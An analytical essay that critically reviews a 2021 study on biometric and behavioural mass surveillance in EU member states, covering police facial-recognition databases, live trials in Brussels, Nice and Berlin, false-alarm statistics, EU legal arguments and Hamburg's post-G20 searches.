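# Biometric and Behavioural Mass Surveillance in EU Member States: the 2021 study for the Greens/EFA group

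## How the study was made and what it counted

*Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (2021), by Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, is a study of how police forces, cities and companies in the European Union use software to recognise faces and track behaviour in public places. The Greens/EFA group, an alliance of green and regionalist parties in the European Parliament, commissioned it in February 2021 and published it that October. The group was then the fourth largest in the Parliament and wanted a ban on biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliamentary group maps biometric mass surveillance across bloc, calls for ban*. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April, and the Parliament had not yet settled its position.

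Francesco Ragazzi, an associate professor of international relations at Leiden University, coordinated the study. Elif Mendos Kuskonmaz teaches law at the University of Portsmouth and studies surveillance and privacy. Ildikó Z Plájás, an anthropologist and visual ethnographer, and Ruben van de Ven, who moved from media art to a doctorate in political science, both worked at Leiden. Ben Wagner of TU Delft works on technology policy and human rights. These four social scientists and one lawyer relied heavily on IPVM, a firm that reports on video-surveillance products, for information on how cameras and algorithms work.

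The researchers relied mostly on documents from governments, local authorities, international bodies, NGOs and companies, and on academic literature. For some of the case studies they also interviewed people by telephone or video call. They complain at length that little is published because vendors invoke trade secrets and governments invoke national security, and that citizens often learn of a system only after it is running. A country's absence from their lists is therefore weak evidence that no such surveillance happens there.

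The same caution applies to the interactive map that came with the study, which is good for finding out who sold what to whom but poor for comparing countries. It links projects to their suppliers, some in China, in Japan and on the American west coast, and includes NGOs and research centres. The data come from a database that Ragazzi's team built in Security Vision, a project funded by the European Research Council, according to CORDIS's *The Algorithmic Security Politics of Computer Vision*. For France, the team took over data already collected by Technopolice, a project by activists against police surveillance technology. Biometric Update reported clusters in the Low Countries, Hungary and France. These probably show in part where people had looked, since four of the five authors worked in the Netherlands and France had a ready-made dataset.

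The study's definition of "public spaces" covers streets and squares, as well as privately owned places that the public enters, such as shopping malls and stadiums. The study excludes systems that private actors run in private spaces like homes (unless these systems have public consequences), technology that EU companies export, and surveillance outside the EU's public spaces, for instance at its Mediterranean borders. It nevertheless includes several London systems, although the United Kingdom had left the EU in January 2020.

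### From a face to a match

Facial recognition starts with an image, which may be controlled, such as a passport photograph with even light and a frontal view, or uncontrolled, such as a frame from a camera in a station. The software first looks for faces in the picture, as a phone does when it draws a rectangle around somebody's head. This step, called face detection, does not identify the person. An algorithm then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding. The algorithm has been trained on many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

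The operator has already put the watchlist, the set of stored faces that the system looks for, through the same procedure. If *u* is the vector of a passer-by and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the vectors on the watchlist, the software calculates how similar *u* is to each *v* and reports a match when the best score reaches a threshold *t*. The threshold is necessary because two photographs of one person practically never yield the same numbers. Ragazzi and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe the process at one point as a search for "identical vectors".

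The threshold *t* that the operator sets determines which errors the system makes. Lowering it raises both the hit rate (the share of passages by listed people that the system recognises) and the false-alarm rate (the share of unlisted passers-by whom it wrongly flags). In a crowd, even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Kayser-Bril gives an example in *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, a survey for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch that he updated in June 2020. With an error rate of 1%, 10,000 people whom nobody is looking for produce 100 alarms. If only two or three wanted people walk past in the same period, nearly every alarm is false. He cites a 2018 London test in which two of the 104 matches were correct.

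Image quality also limits the software, which generally needs about 300 pixels per metre, or some 45 pixels across a face fifteen centimetres wide. Most surveillance cameras have only two to four megapixels to cover a whole scene. They also hang overhead, where they capture faces at bad angles, and the faces may be poorly lit or partly hidden by sunglasses, masks or other people's heads. Vendors often advertise a single accuracy score from tests by the American standards institute NIST, but they obtain those scores under controlled conditions, unlike those in a railway concourse.

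Verification is a one-to-one comparison, in which the system checks whether a face matches one stored face, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system compares an unknown face with many stored faces and often returns a list of likely candidates with scores instead of a single name. Remote biometric identification (RBI) is identification at a distance, by the face or other bodily features. It can be done live on running camera feeds, which the AI Act calls "real-time". Investigators can also do it afterwards by searching recorded images against a database, which the legal and technical literature calls "post", "ex-post" or "forensic" identification.

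The term in the study's title is broader. The study defines biometric data as any data about the body that can identify or monitor people and is hard to alter, such as the face, fingerprints or iris. Behavioural data concern the unique ways individuals behave, including their expressions, movements and voice. Biometric mass surveillance is the monitoring, tracking or processing of such data "indiscriminately and in a generalised manner without a prior criminal suspicion". Live identification fits this definition easily, because a system searching for one listed person has to analyse every face in the crowd. But the study adds that the surveillance works by checking people against a database, which fits behavioural surveillance poorly. The Rotterdam streetlamps, one of the study's own cases, tracked how people moved without comparing them with any list.

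### Eleven states and their databases

The study counted 11 of the 27 member states where investigators searched biometric databases by face: Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Slovenia. This was the figure that made the headlines. Typically, police run a still from a surveillance camera against a collection of mugshots.

Biometric and Behavioural Mass Surveillance in EU Member States takes its count of eleven states using facial recognition from TELEFI, an EU-funded project of six police and forensic institutions from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden. According to the European Association for Biometrics (EAB), the project studied how facial recognition serves criminal investigations and whether member states could exchange facial images under the Prüm framework, through which they already share DNA profiles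 and fingerprints. The number therefore comes from institutions that use the technology and were preparing to use it more, so it can't be attributed to the Greens' campaign. By June 2020 Kayser-Bril had also counted eleven, by asking police forces directly. The two counts probably don't cover the same countries, because TELEFI lists Lithuania as a user, while a Lithuanian police spokesperson refused to tell AlgorithmWatch whether the force used face recognition.

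Ragazzi and colleagues say that seven more countries expect to acquire the capability, but they list eight: Croatia, the Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Sweden, Cyprus and Estonia. They also list Portugal among nine states that have rejected the technology or have no plans for it, with Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovakia. According to Biometric Update's *EAB webinar looks at facial recognition for criminal investigations in EU countries*, Andra Sirgmets of the Estonian Forensic Science Institute, a TELEFI partner, gave the project's result as eleven states in 2020 and seven more by the end of 2021. Eleven, seven and nine add up to the EU's 27 member states, which works only if Portugal belongs with the nine. The study's footnotes also suggest this, since the one attached to Portugal describes Romania's system.

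Nobody caught this before publication or for some time after. Greens/EFA (2021) repeated both lists in the web version, and Bertuzzi reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies Already Used In 11 EU Countries And Counting*, an EurActiv article on the study, that eight more countries, including Portugal, would follow. The PDF shows other signs of haste. The map of the eleven states, which comes from TELEFI, still has a note under it asking the Greens to have a new one drawn. The slip hardly affects the argument, because about two thirds of the 27 states had the capability or were about to get it, whether the count is 18 or 19.

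The chapter on Brussels Airport describes Belgium as one of two European countries that have not yet authorised facial recognition, the other being Spain. The likely source is Kayser-Bril, who wrote that just two countries, Spain and Belgium, "do not allow it yet". The study's own survey lists nine states without plans to use the technology, including Belgium but not Spain. Both statements can be true, because a state may have no law against a technology and still not intend to buy it. But the study never draws that distinction, and the Belgian chapter gives the impression that Belgium is one of the last holdouts and will soon give in to pressure. The survey's count of nine states, a third of the Union, weakens any suggestion that adoption everywhere was only a matter of time.

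The study gives these database sizes: 6.2 million individuals in INPOL, the German police information system; 21 million individuals in TAJ, the French criminal records database; 9 million in the Italian system AFIS; and 30 million templates (stored face vectors) in Hungary's Facial Image Registry. The school databases it discusses for comparison held a few hundred entries. One page later, the study reports that INPOL contained 5.8 million images of about 3.6 million people as of March 2020. The earlier figure of 6.2 million is close to this number of images, so it probably counts images rather than people.

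If that happened with Germany, it may have happened with the other countries, whose figures come from the same appendix of the TELEFI report. The Hungarian figure cannot be a number of residents, as the country has fewer than ten million. It would be a mistake to add these totals up or to rank countries by them, but they still show the order of magnitude. Police in several states could search millions of faces, and one police system included 3.6 million people.

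Finland, Hungary, Latvia and the Netherlands allowed searches of civil databases, while the other seven countries allowed searches only of criminal ones. Hungary's civil databases hold pictures from ordinary document procedures. The study also puts the United Kingdom in the criminal-only group, bringing it to eight. Sirgmets instead emphasised that the databases mainly covered suspects and convicted people, not the general public. She also said that only Hungary had a dedicated legal framework for automated facial recognition. The other states relied on a patchwork of individual laws.

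The miscounts all make facial recognition look somewhat more widespread than it was, but a confusion over terms does more damage. Ragazzi and colleagues classify the police searches as "forensic authentication" and describe them as one-to-one, but by their own definitions, a detective who runs an unknown face against 3.6 million people is performing identification. The label matters because they write that authentication does not currently pose a risk of biometric mass surveillance, and that the rules of judicial investigation should in principle keep forensic searches from becoming such a risk. Yet they recommend that the EU prohibit after-the-fact identification on the ground that it amounts to mass surveillance. The survey cannot settle which position is right for the eleven states, since it counts capabilities and contains no figures on how often, or against whom, the police used them.

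### Live identification

Live identification was much scarcer. The authors found seven deployments in public spaces and four in commercial ones.

| Site | Type of space | Called a pilot? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brussels Airport, Zaventem (Belgium) | Public | Yes |
| Budapest (Hungary) | Public | No |
| Nice, during the Carnival (France) | Public | Yes |
| Südkreuz railway station, Berlin (Germany) | Public | Yes |
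| Korte Putstraat, 's-Hertogenbosch, Carnival 2019 (Netherlands) | Public | Yes |
| Como (Italy) | Public | Yes |
| Estación Sur, Madrid (Spain) | Public | No |
| Brøndby IF football stadium (Denmark) | Commercial | No |
| Metz football stadium (France) | Commercial | Yes |
| Ifema trade-fair centre (Spain) | Commercial | No |
| Mercadona supermarkets in Mallorca, Zaragoza and Valencia (Spain) | Commercial | No |

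Five of the seven public deployments were pilots, and the Italian data protection authority had recently struck down the one in Como. In 's-Hertogenbosch, the system led to two people being turned away from a street of shops and bars, and it is unknown how many others it wrongly flagged. At Brøndby, supporters pass a camera at the gate, and software compares each face with the club's own database of unwanted visitors.

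The commercial figure is a minimum. The authors believe the true number is "much higher", but shops and stadiums have no duty to publish what they install. The public list may have gaps too. The same chapter mentions facial recognition among the features of an experimental surveillance system around the Johan Cruijff ArenA in Amsterdam, but neither list includes the arena.

Systems that analyse images or sound without identifying anyone were far more numerous. In Toulouse the city council commissioned IBM to connect 30 cameras to software that raises an alert at "abnormal events", such as crowd movements or abandoned luggage. Saint-Étienne tried out microphones that listened for suspicious noises. In Marbella, where regional law forbids biometric identification without consent, the police could search footage for a person by clothing, age, gender and hair colour. The study found emotion recognition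 in two projects, in Nice and Eindhoven, and the Eindhoven one was never tested. It states flatly that nobody in Europe deploys gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk, but its Belgian chapter says the city of Kortrijk tracks people across its cameras by "walking style or clothing". Perhaps the Kortrijk software only follows people from one camera to the next without identifying them. If not, the two passages conflict, and the study's finding on gait is unreliable.

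The German chapter describes "half" of the German deployments as tests in one place and "two thirds" in another. Both fractions refer to the tests in Berlin and Mannheim. These make up two thirds of the deployments if Hamburg is the only other one counted, and half if the INPOL searches are counted as a fourth.

### Parts of a larger system

Ragazzi and colleagues concluded that live identification was "a rare occurrence". The press release, as carried by Statewatch (2021), described an "alarming expansion" of biometric mass surveillance, which is hard to justify from seven deployments, five of them pilots. Ragazzi and colleagues were worried about how existing systems could be combined. National police forces were building or upgrading databases so that software could search them by face, while cities and local police kept testing live cameras with recognition software. Different authorities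 did these things for different reasons, but a state that connected the two, and changed the law to allow it, could check everyone in a square against millions of stored faces. Using a system or database for purposes beyond its original one is called function creep.

The miscounts do not undermine this argument, which depends only on large searchable databases existing and live trials continuing. The argument is weaker where it connects the two. The airport police in Brussels used blacklists they had drawn up themselves, and the Berlin watchlist consisted of volunteers, so neither trial used a national database. The law had also proved a real obstacle, as in Como. The 2021 study showed that the components existed, but not that any government was combining them.

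Some later evidence supports them. *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026) describes how eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large police and migration databases, is connecting them and adding facial recognition. Most of the work is due to be finished in 2026. The new Entry/Exit System records the facial images and fingerprints of travellers on short-stay visas when they cross an external border, and keeps them for three years. France offers a closer parallel. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reported on an investigation by the news outlet Disclose and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. According to the investigation, officers photograph people with police-issued mobile devices and match their faces against TAJ, which French law reserves for specially authorised officers in the course of an investigation.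 If the report is right, this is function creep in one of the databases the study counted, although photographing one person at an identity check is still much more limited than scanning a whole crowd with a camera.

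## Live facial recognition in Brussels, Nice and Berlin

### Brussels Airport

In early 2017 Brussels Airport acquired four cameras with facial recognition software for the airport police. The software cut snapshots of faces out of the video, stored each as an individual record and compared the records with blacklists that the police had drawn up. According to Ragazzi and colleagues, skin colour, glasses, moustaches and beards led to so many false matches that the police partly disconnected the system in March 2017. The study does not give the number of false matches.

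The COC, which supervises how Belgian police handle information, knew nothing about the cameras until July 2019, when Marc De Mesmaeker, the head of the federal police, mentioned them in an interview with the magazine *Knack*. Ragazzi and colleagues took the interview to mean that the technology was already in use. But Brussels Express' *Facial recognition cameras at Brussels Airport "have no legal basis", says lawyer* quotes De Mesmaeker as saying "We will soon be introducing this technology". Perhaps the police were planning to relaunch a system they had already tried.

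The COC asked for details at once and inspected the site on 9 August. The study is unclear about what was still running by then. One sentence contrasts the matching step, which had "not been de-activated", with the snapshot step, which was "still in place", although both phrases mean that the step was still running. Most likely the police had turned off the matching while the software went on making snapshots, which would explain why the COC's decision depended on the snapshots.

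De Mesmaeker relied on the Police Act, which the Belgian parliament had amended in March 2018 to let the police use "smart" cameras. He conceded that the Act did not permit a database for facial recognition, but argued that it permitted real-time recognition. The police said they meant to work without a database, according to The Brussels Times' *Inquiry into investigation project for Zaventem's facial recognition cameras*.

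The COC accepted that the legal definition of a smart camera was broad and that the bill's explanatory memorandum gave facial recognition as an example. But the Act did not specify when the police could use facial recognition or what they could store, and it provided for a technical database only for number plates. The software has to make a record of a face before it can compare that face with a blacklist. At the airport these records existed for a fraction of a second, but the COC held that they still formed a biometric database, which no law authorised. The amendment also came a year after the police had partly disconnected the system, so it could not have covered the original trial.

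The ruling concerned a missing legal basis, which parliament could supply, and Ragazzi and colleagues expected the legal obstacles to fall before long. In May 2022, however, the Belgian parliament was considering a moratorium on biometric surveillance, according to Statewatch's *EU: MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance*. By September 2024, Belgian police were nevertheless using software similar to that used by French police to identify suspects in the Mazan rape case, and the COC insisted on two conditions for its use, as Het Nieuwsblad's *Belgische politie mag Gezichtsherkenningssoftware gebruiken* (2024) reported. This only partly bears out the prediction, because identifying suspects in a known crime differs from scanning an airport.

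### Nice

In Nice, the city government led the push for facial recognition. Mayor Christian Estrosi wanted a "laboratory" of crime prevention, and the city had installed more than 1,962 cameras since 2010. The study gives their density as 27 per square metre, which must be an error for 27 per square kilometre. In 2018 the city signed a three-year, €10.9 million "Safe City" agreement with a group of companies headed by Thales, a defence and security technology company.

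The first facial recognition test under this agreement ran during the Carnival, from 16 February to 2 March 2019, with live software from AnyVision. Fifty volunteers, most of them from the municipality, provided photographs for invented lists of lost people, wanted people and people under restraining orders. The test involved about 1,000 passers-by. The organisers told them about it and asked them to wear a bracelet if they consented to being filmed.

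Consent made the test easier to defend but a poor model of real use, because a wanted person would decline the bracelet. The test also produced no usable evidence on accuracy. When the city asked the CNIL, the French data protection authority, for advice in July 2019, the CNIL replied that it could not assess the experiment because it had no figures on how well the system worked or on the practical effects of any bias by gender or skin colour.

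In February 2019, a high school in Nice and one in Marseille installed facial recognition at their gates to decide who could enter. The Administrative Court of Marseille declared this unlawful on 27 February 2020. The court found that a form signed by the pupils or their parents was not valid consent, because a school has power over its pupils. The schools could not rely on a substantial public interest either, because nobody had shown that badge checks, with video surveillance where appropriate, would be insufficient.

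The judgment is less relevant to the Carnival than its prominence in the study suggests. The court applied the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, to a school. Police searching for suspects come under the Law Enforcement Directive and don't depend on consent. The question of whether a less intrusive method would work applies in both cases, since the directive allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary.

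In November 2019 the CNIL suggested deciding case by case whether to allow facial recognition, and ruling out some uses in advance, such as those involving minors. It never called for a ban in all circumstances. Estrosi accused it of obstructing digital experiments, and the public may have agreed with him. In a national survey that Ragazzi and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents thought facial recognition was justified for securing public spaces, although 51% also thought it lacked transparency, did too little to secure consent and could lead to mass surveillance.

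Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP who led the Greens/EFA campaign for a ban, warned in *Biometric mass surveillance* in early 2022 that the 2024 Paris Olympics could establish such surveillance in Europe. In March 2026, journalists reported that French officers were searching TAJ from their mobile devices, a change in practice that did not involve any city's cameras.

### Berlin Südkreuz

The German federal police ran a much larger test at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which did produce figures. In the first phase, from August 2017 to January 2018, 312 volunteers supplied high-quality photographs for the watchlist. They also carried transponders so that the police knew when a volunteer had walked past. The second phase, from February to July 2018, had 201 volunteers, and the watchlist held two to five pictures of each from the station's own video, to imitate the poorer images that police often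 have of a suspect. Three of the station's cameras fed three competing products.

| System | Hit rate, first phase | Hit rate, second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BioSurveillance (Herta Security) | 68.5% | 82.8% |
| Morpho Video Investigator (IDEMIA) | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| AnyVision | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| All three combined | 84.9% | 91.2% |

The combined system raised an alarm if any one of the three products reported a match. This catches more of the people on the watchlist, but it also includes the false alarms from all three products. Ragazzi and colleagues mention the increase in false alarms but don't give a rate.

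The rates are in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), the German government's answer to questions from the Left party's members of parliament. Citing the federal police report, the members put the combined false-alarm rate at 0.67% in the first phase and 0.34% in the second. The government's own counts, which cover only the days that the police checked afterwards, are 4,397 false alarms among about 930,000 people in the first phase (0.47%) and 6,760 among about 2.01 million in the second (0.34%). The members also give a lower combined hit rate for the first phase, 76.7%, so the first-phase figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The second-phase figures are more consistent. The systems missed 567 of 6,835 checked passages, or 8.3%, close to the 8.8% implied by a hit rate of 91.2%.

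About 26,000 people a day walked past the test cameras, so the combined system would have raised roughly 120 false alarms a day at the first phase's rate and 90 at the second's. The members of parliament got 600 by applying the 0.67% rate to the 90,000 people they thought used the station, assuming that the cameras would scan all of them.

Requiring systems to agree before raising an alarm cut the false-alarm rate to 0.00018% and the hit rate to about two thirds. The IDEMIA product recognised less than a third of the volunteers' passages, so the two-thirds figure presumably comes from the other two products.

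False alarms also become more frequent as the watchlist grows, because each added face is another that a passer-by might resemble. If each comparison has a probability *p* of producing a false match, the probability of a false alarm for a passer-by compared with *n* faces is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *np* while that number is small. This crudely assumes that the comparisons are independent. Given a rate of 0.47% for 312 people, a list of 600 would give about 0.9%, and a list of the 3.6 million people in the German police database INPOL would set off an alarm for practically everyone. Ragazzi and colleagues feared that live cameras would be connected to a national database. That would have required far better software than the police had at Südkreuz, or a threshold so strict that it missed many of the people they were looking for.

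The police concluded that two of the three products were fit for practical use. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that campaigns on digital rights, called the results unconvincing and deliberately embellished. It objected to the small number of participants, the quality of the photographs and the low hit rates. The charge of embellishment has some merit, since the best single product missed nearly a third of passages in the first phase and the higher combined figure came with more false alarms. The club also called the results "manipulated", but that is hard to justify from these numbers because the police acknowledged the trade-off in their report.

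The members of parliament criticised the second phase because the systems only had to recognise pictures from the same station's cameras. The government replied that other stations had similar equipment and that it saw no effect on the result. It gave no breakdown of the volunteers by skin colour, age or sex. It relied on officers to check each alarm and discard the false ones, but admitted that the test had not included this step.

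The German coalition in office in May 2022 wanted an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to Statewatch. By April 2026 Germany was planning to let the federal police and other authorities run retrospective searches matching faces against publicly accessible internet data (AlgorithmWatch, 2026). In June 2026 the Berlin city parliament held a hearing on the city government's plans for AI-supported video surveillance (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026). In July a Bundestag committee reported on a bill to modernise the Federal Police Act of 1994, the law on which the interior ministry had based the Südkreuz test.

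### Error rates of "up to 99 percent"

The campaign for a ban made a much more dramatic claim about accuracy. Greens/EFA's press release *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (6 October 2021) says facial surveillance has "error rates of up to 99%" and concludes that it has nothing to do with targeted searches. Patrick Breyer repeated the figure in the 2022 statement about the Olympics. Neither text gives a source. The press release came out three weeks before Ragazzi's study, and none of the rates from Südkreuz is close to 99%.

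The nearest earlier figure comes from Britain, where the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in 2018 that 98% of the matches made by London's Metropolitan Police had been wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Police's Facial Recognition Systems Are Wrong Up To 98%*. ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* adds that the force had stored the biometric data of 102 innocent people. This fits the London result that Kayser-Bril cites, two correct matches out of 104. The number can't be traced beyond the press release, so the campaign may have rounded it up or taken it from somewhere else.

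An error rate of 99% can be correct, but only as a share of alerts. In an illustrative case, 90,000 people pass through a station in a day, and one of them is on the watchlist. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the system would produce an average of 0.8 correct alerts and about 90 false ones (0.001 × 89,999). About 99.1% of the 90.8 alerts would be wrong, even though the software classifies 99.9% of the passers-by correctly.

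The share of wrong alerts is *f*(*N* − *m*) / [*f*(*N* − *m*) + *hm*], where *m* of *N* passers-by are listed, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This share depends heavily on how many listed people pass by. With 100 of them in the same crowd, it drops to 53%. With one listed person and the strict setting from Südkreuz, it would be about 20%.

The same effect has since appeared in London. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at railway stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Every alert was therefore wrong, even though the software wrongly flagged only one face in more than 330,000. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year and reported 10 false alerts, according to The Star's *On London's streets,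 facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), or 12, according to the force's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

The phrase "error rates of up to 99%" is misleading because most readers will take it to mean that the software gets 99 faces out of 100 wrong. It is defensible to say that when the police look for very few people in a very large crowd, most of the people the system flags may be innocent. That is a good reason to worry about what officers do after an alert. But the 99% claim was already wrong as a judgement of the technology in 2021, and the London figures have made it even less accurate.

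### Whether a search for one person is mass surveillance

The study's argument for a ban would apply even to software that never made a mistake, so it does not depend on the 99% figure. A live system has to scan everybody in a crowd to find one listed person. Scanning a face is biometric processing, even if the operator deletes the result at once. Processing everybody's biometric data without suspicion is mass surveillance, so live identification is too, however short the watchlist and even if the police call it "targeted".

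The system clearly scans everybody. At Südkreuz it checked some 26,000 people a day to find a few hundred volunteers. Confining the cameras to one place reduces the number of people scanned, but the system still scans everyone there. Ragazzi and colleagues therefore doubt that a geographical limit would make live identification targeted, although the EU's Court of Justice accepted such a limit for retaining traffic and location data in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020).

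The claim about deletion is also sound. EU law treats an ordinary video image of a person as personal data, and the image becomes biometric data once software processes it in a way that allows unique identification. The COC reached a similar conclusion about snapshots that lasted a fraction of a second. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court of Justice held that automated analysis interferes with the right to data protection even when the authorities have not first collected the data. That case concerned communications data, so it supports the point about faces by analogy.

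The German government, by contrast, saw no interference at Südkreuz substantially beyond that of ordinary video surveillance, since a match had no legal consequences and the police deleted the data within the statutory periods. That reasoning may be adequate for a test with volunteers, but it hardly applies to a system meant to let officers stop people. In The Star, the Metropolitan Police described the comparison as a "very fleeting engagement of two biometric templates", and so conceded that the system makes a template of each passer-by. Fast deletion reduces the intrusion, and a court should consider that when weighing proportionality, but the system has still processed the data.

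Calling live facial recognition "mass surveillance" is more open to dispute, because the label depends on the definition that Ragazzi and colleagues chose. Their legal chapter applies that definition to *personal* data of any kind. It would therefore also cover number-plate cameras, which process such data on every passing car without suspicion and are allowed under Belgian law. De Mesmaeker used the comparison to make facial recognition look ordinary. A good reply is that people can leave a car at home but not their face, and that a face may reveal ethnic origin. However, this shifts the objection from scanning everybody to the kind of data scanned.

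The judgments the study cites here mostly concern storage. In *S and Marper v UK*, the European Court of Human Rights condemned the blanket retention of biometric data, and in *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2*, the Court of Justice rejected the mass retention of traffic and location data. A live system that immediately discards every non-match doesn't build such an archive. The rulings show that judges object to treating everybody as a suspect, but they don't settle whether a momentary scan is as bad as a stored record.

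The legal chapter is also hard to reconcile with the ban. Ragazzi and colleagues argue there that fundamental rights law rules out biometric surveillance that leads to mass surveillance, and that live use in public spaces is inherently mass surveillance. But they accept that targeted biometric surveillance may be lawful where it is strictly necessary against terrorism or serious crime, with safeguards, legal remedies and review by a court or independent body. They take further conditions for automated analysis from *La Quadrature du Net*, including reliable, non-discriminatory models and a human check of every positive result. These conditions would never apply if live identification in public were always unlawful.

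One way to reconcile the conditions with the ban is to read the conditions as what judges might accept and the ban as a proposal to legislators, who can forbid things that judges would tolerate. On that reading, the fact that everyone gets scanned is not enough to justify a ban. Its supporters also have to show that no gain in security justifies the scanning, or that the safeguards fail in practice. The AI Act later took a middle course, a prohibition with exceptions.

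The three sites offer some evidence that safeguards fail. The COC learned of the Brussels cameras from a magazine, more than two years late. The CNIL could not get figures from Nice, and the Berlin test left out the human check. London offers evidence on the other side. The Metropolitan Police credit live facial recognition with more than 2,100 arrests and, according to The Star, have never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

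The two claimants who took the London force to court over live facial recognition argued more narrowly than the study does. According to the High Court's judgment of April 2026 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), they stressed that the overwhelming majority of people scanned are not suspected of anything, but they did not contend that live use is unlawful in principle. The court ruled for the police, and one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is seeking to appeal with the support of Big Brother Watch.

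## Recorded images and behaviour tracking in Hamburg, Hungary and Rotterdam

### Hamburg after the G20 summit

The Hamburg police used facial recognition software on recordings, months after the events, whereas the systems in Brussels, Nice and Berlin checked faces as people walked past. The G20 summit of July 2017 had brought large protests and serious riots to Hamburg, and a special police commission called "Schwarzer Block" (Black Bloc) collected about 100 terabytes of pictures and video to find the offenders.

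Ragazzi and colleagues' figures for the facial recognition database, 100 terabytes and 100,000 people, are both doubtful. The Hamburg data protection commissioner's office (HmbBfDI) investigated the system and in December 2018 ordered the police to delete part of it. According to that order, *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018), the police had loaded only about 17 terabytes into the software, and there were no figures for the number of people or face templates.

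The 17 terabytes came to 31,637 files by August 2018, about half of them videos. The police had made some of the recordings. Others came from the media, the internet and surveillance cameras at eight S-Bahn (suburban railway) stations, whose footage mostly covered several days. The public sent in 14,334 more files through a federal police portal, and officers discarded over 4,500 of these as irrelevant. A file was relevant if it had some connection in time and place with the riots, even if it showed no crime. Officers loaded the station footage without looking at it first. They left out 83.6 terabytes of footage from underground stations only because exporting and analysing it would have taken too long and the server lacked space.

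Loading began in November 2017 and took eight weeks. Videmo 360 searched every file for faces and measured features such as the distance between the eyes, the shape of the nose and the hairline. It stored the measurements as a template, with the video's name and the time the face appeared. The software did not use gait or clothing, and it could miss a masked or sharply turned face.

Hamburg police searched for a suspect in a database of mostly unknown people, whereas police usually compare an unknown face with a database of known people. Officers watched the police footage themselves, and when they saw someone apparently committing an offence, they asked the prosecutor to approve a search. They combined the suspect's face from the video with a police photograph, if they had one, and the software compared it with every template. After about ten minutes, it listed the likely matches. An officer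 removed the wrong ones, added the right ones to the suspect's file and searched again until no new matches appeared. A file could grow to more than 2,000 images. Another investigator then assessed the result.

The police had carried out 782 searches by September 2019, according to *Face recognition after G20* (2019). By November 2018 the system had helped them identify four people. Schneider (2018), in *G20–SoKo Gesichtserkennungssoftware II*, a parliamentary question to the Hamburg government, cited media reports that the software had identified comparatively few suspects, although police representatives praised it and planned to expand its use. The number of people identified is a poor measure of success, because the police also searched for suspects they already knew, to trace what they had done before and after an offence. The police reported finding in several cases that a suspect had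 taken part in other crimes.

### The deletion order and the court

Johannes Caspar, the commissioner, objected to the templates but not to the footage. Most of the people whose faces the software had measured had given the police no reason to measure them. Some had only taken an S-Bahn train between 6 and 10 July. Caspar argued that the police could use the templates to reconstruct where people had gone, whom they had met and which demonstrations they had attended.

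The police relied on section 48 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows authorities to process biometric data for law enforcement where this is strictly necessary. Caspar considered such a general clause too vague for so serious an intrusion. He wanted the legislature to specify which offences justify such a database, what material the police may put into it and for how long, and to add safeguards such as a judge's approval.

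The police went to court and kept searching in the meantime. They argued that the software only made lawfully collected footage usable, and that officers would need years to view it all themselves. A prosecutor had ordered each search for a specific investigation, and an officer checked the matches. The results could also clear a suspect. A senior prosecutor told the court that he had restricted the searches to medium and serious crime.

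This is a good argument for the individual searches, but the safeguards were looser than it suggests. The prosecutor had never put his restriction in writing, and the police had not drawn up the formal order that should have established the database. The Hamburg government had already reported the four identifications when the police claimed that the system could not identify anyone because it had no link to other databases. Those identifications were possible partly because officers had filmed people's identity papers during checks.

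The administrative court annulled Caspar's order on 23 October 2019 (Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg, *17 K 203/19*). The judges held that he had assessed uses he thought possible, such as movement profiles, instead of what the police were doing. They also held that he could not block a federal law by declaring it too vague, that section 48 did cover the database, and that the software was strictly necessary.

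The reasoning on necessity is close to circular. The judges asked whether the police needed the software to search this collection in the way they had planned, which they clearly did. Caspar had asked whether they needed it to prosecute crimes effectively. Before the hearing, he pointed out in HmbBfDI's *Mündliche Verhandlung zum Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware* that investigators had looked for suspects without automated facial recognition before the summit. If the police can define their task as searching everything they have collected, the test of strict necessity will rule out very little.

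Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20* reported that Caspar applied for leave to appeal. *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Gipfel’* (2020) reported that his office announced in May 2020 that the police had deleted the biometric database. More than a year later, Ragazzi and colleagues still wrote that Caspar had failed to get the database deleted. They may be right that the police kept the footage, which his order did not cover.

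### Hungary's camera footage and facial image registry

In 2018 the Hungarian interior ministry proposed bringing together footage from about 35,000 cameras in a Governmental Data Centre. The project, called Szitakötő (Dragonfly), had an estimated budget of 50 billion forints (€160 million). It covers cameras in streets, squares and car parks, as well as those run by banks, the public road company and Budapest's transport authority. The planned 25,000 terabytes of data are 250 times what the Hamburg commission collected.

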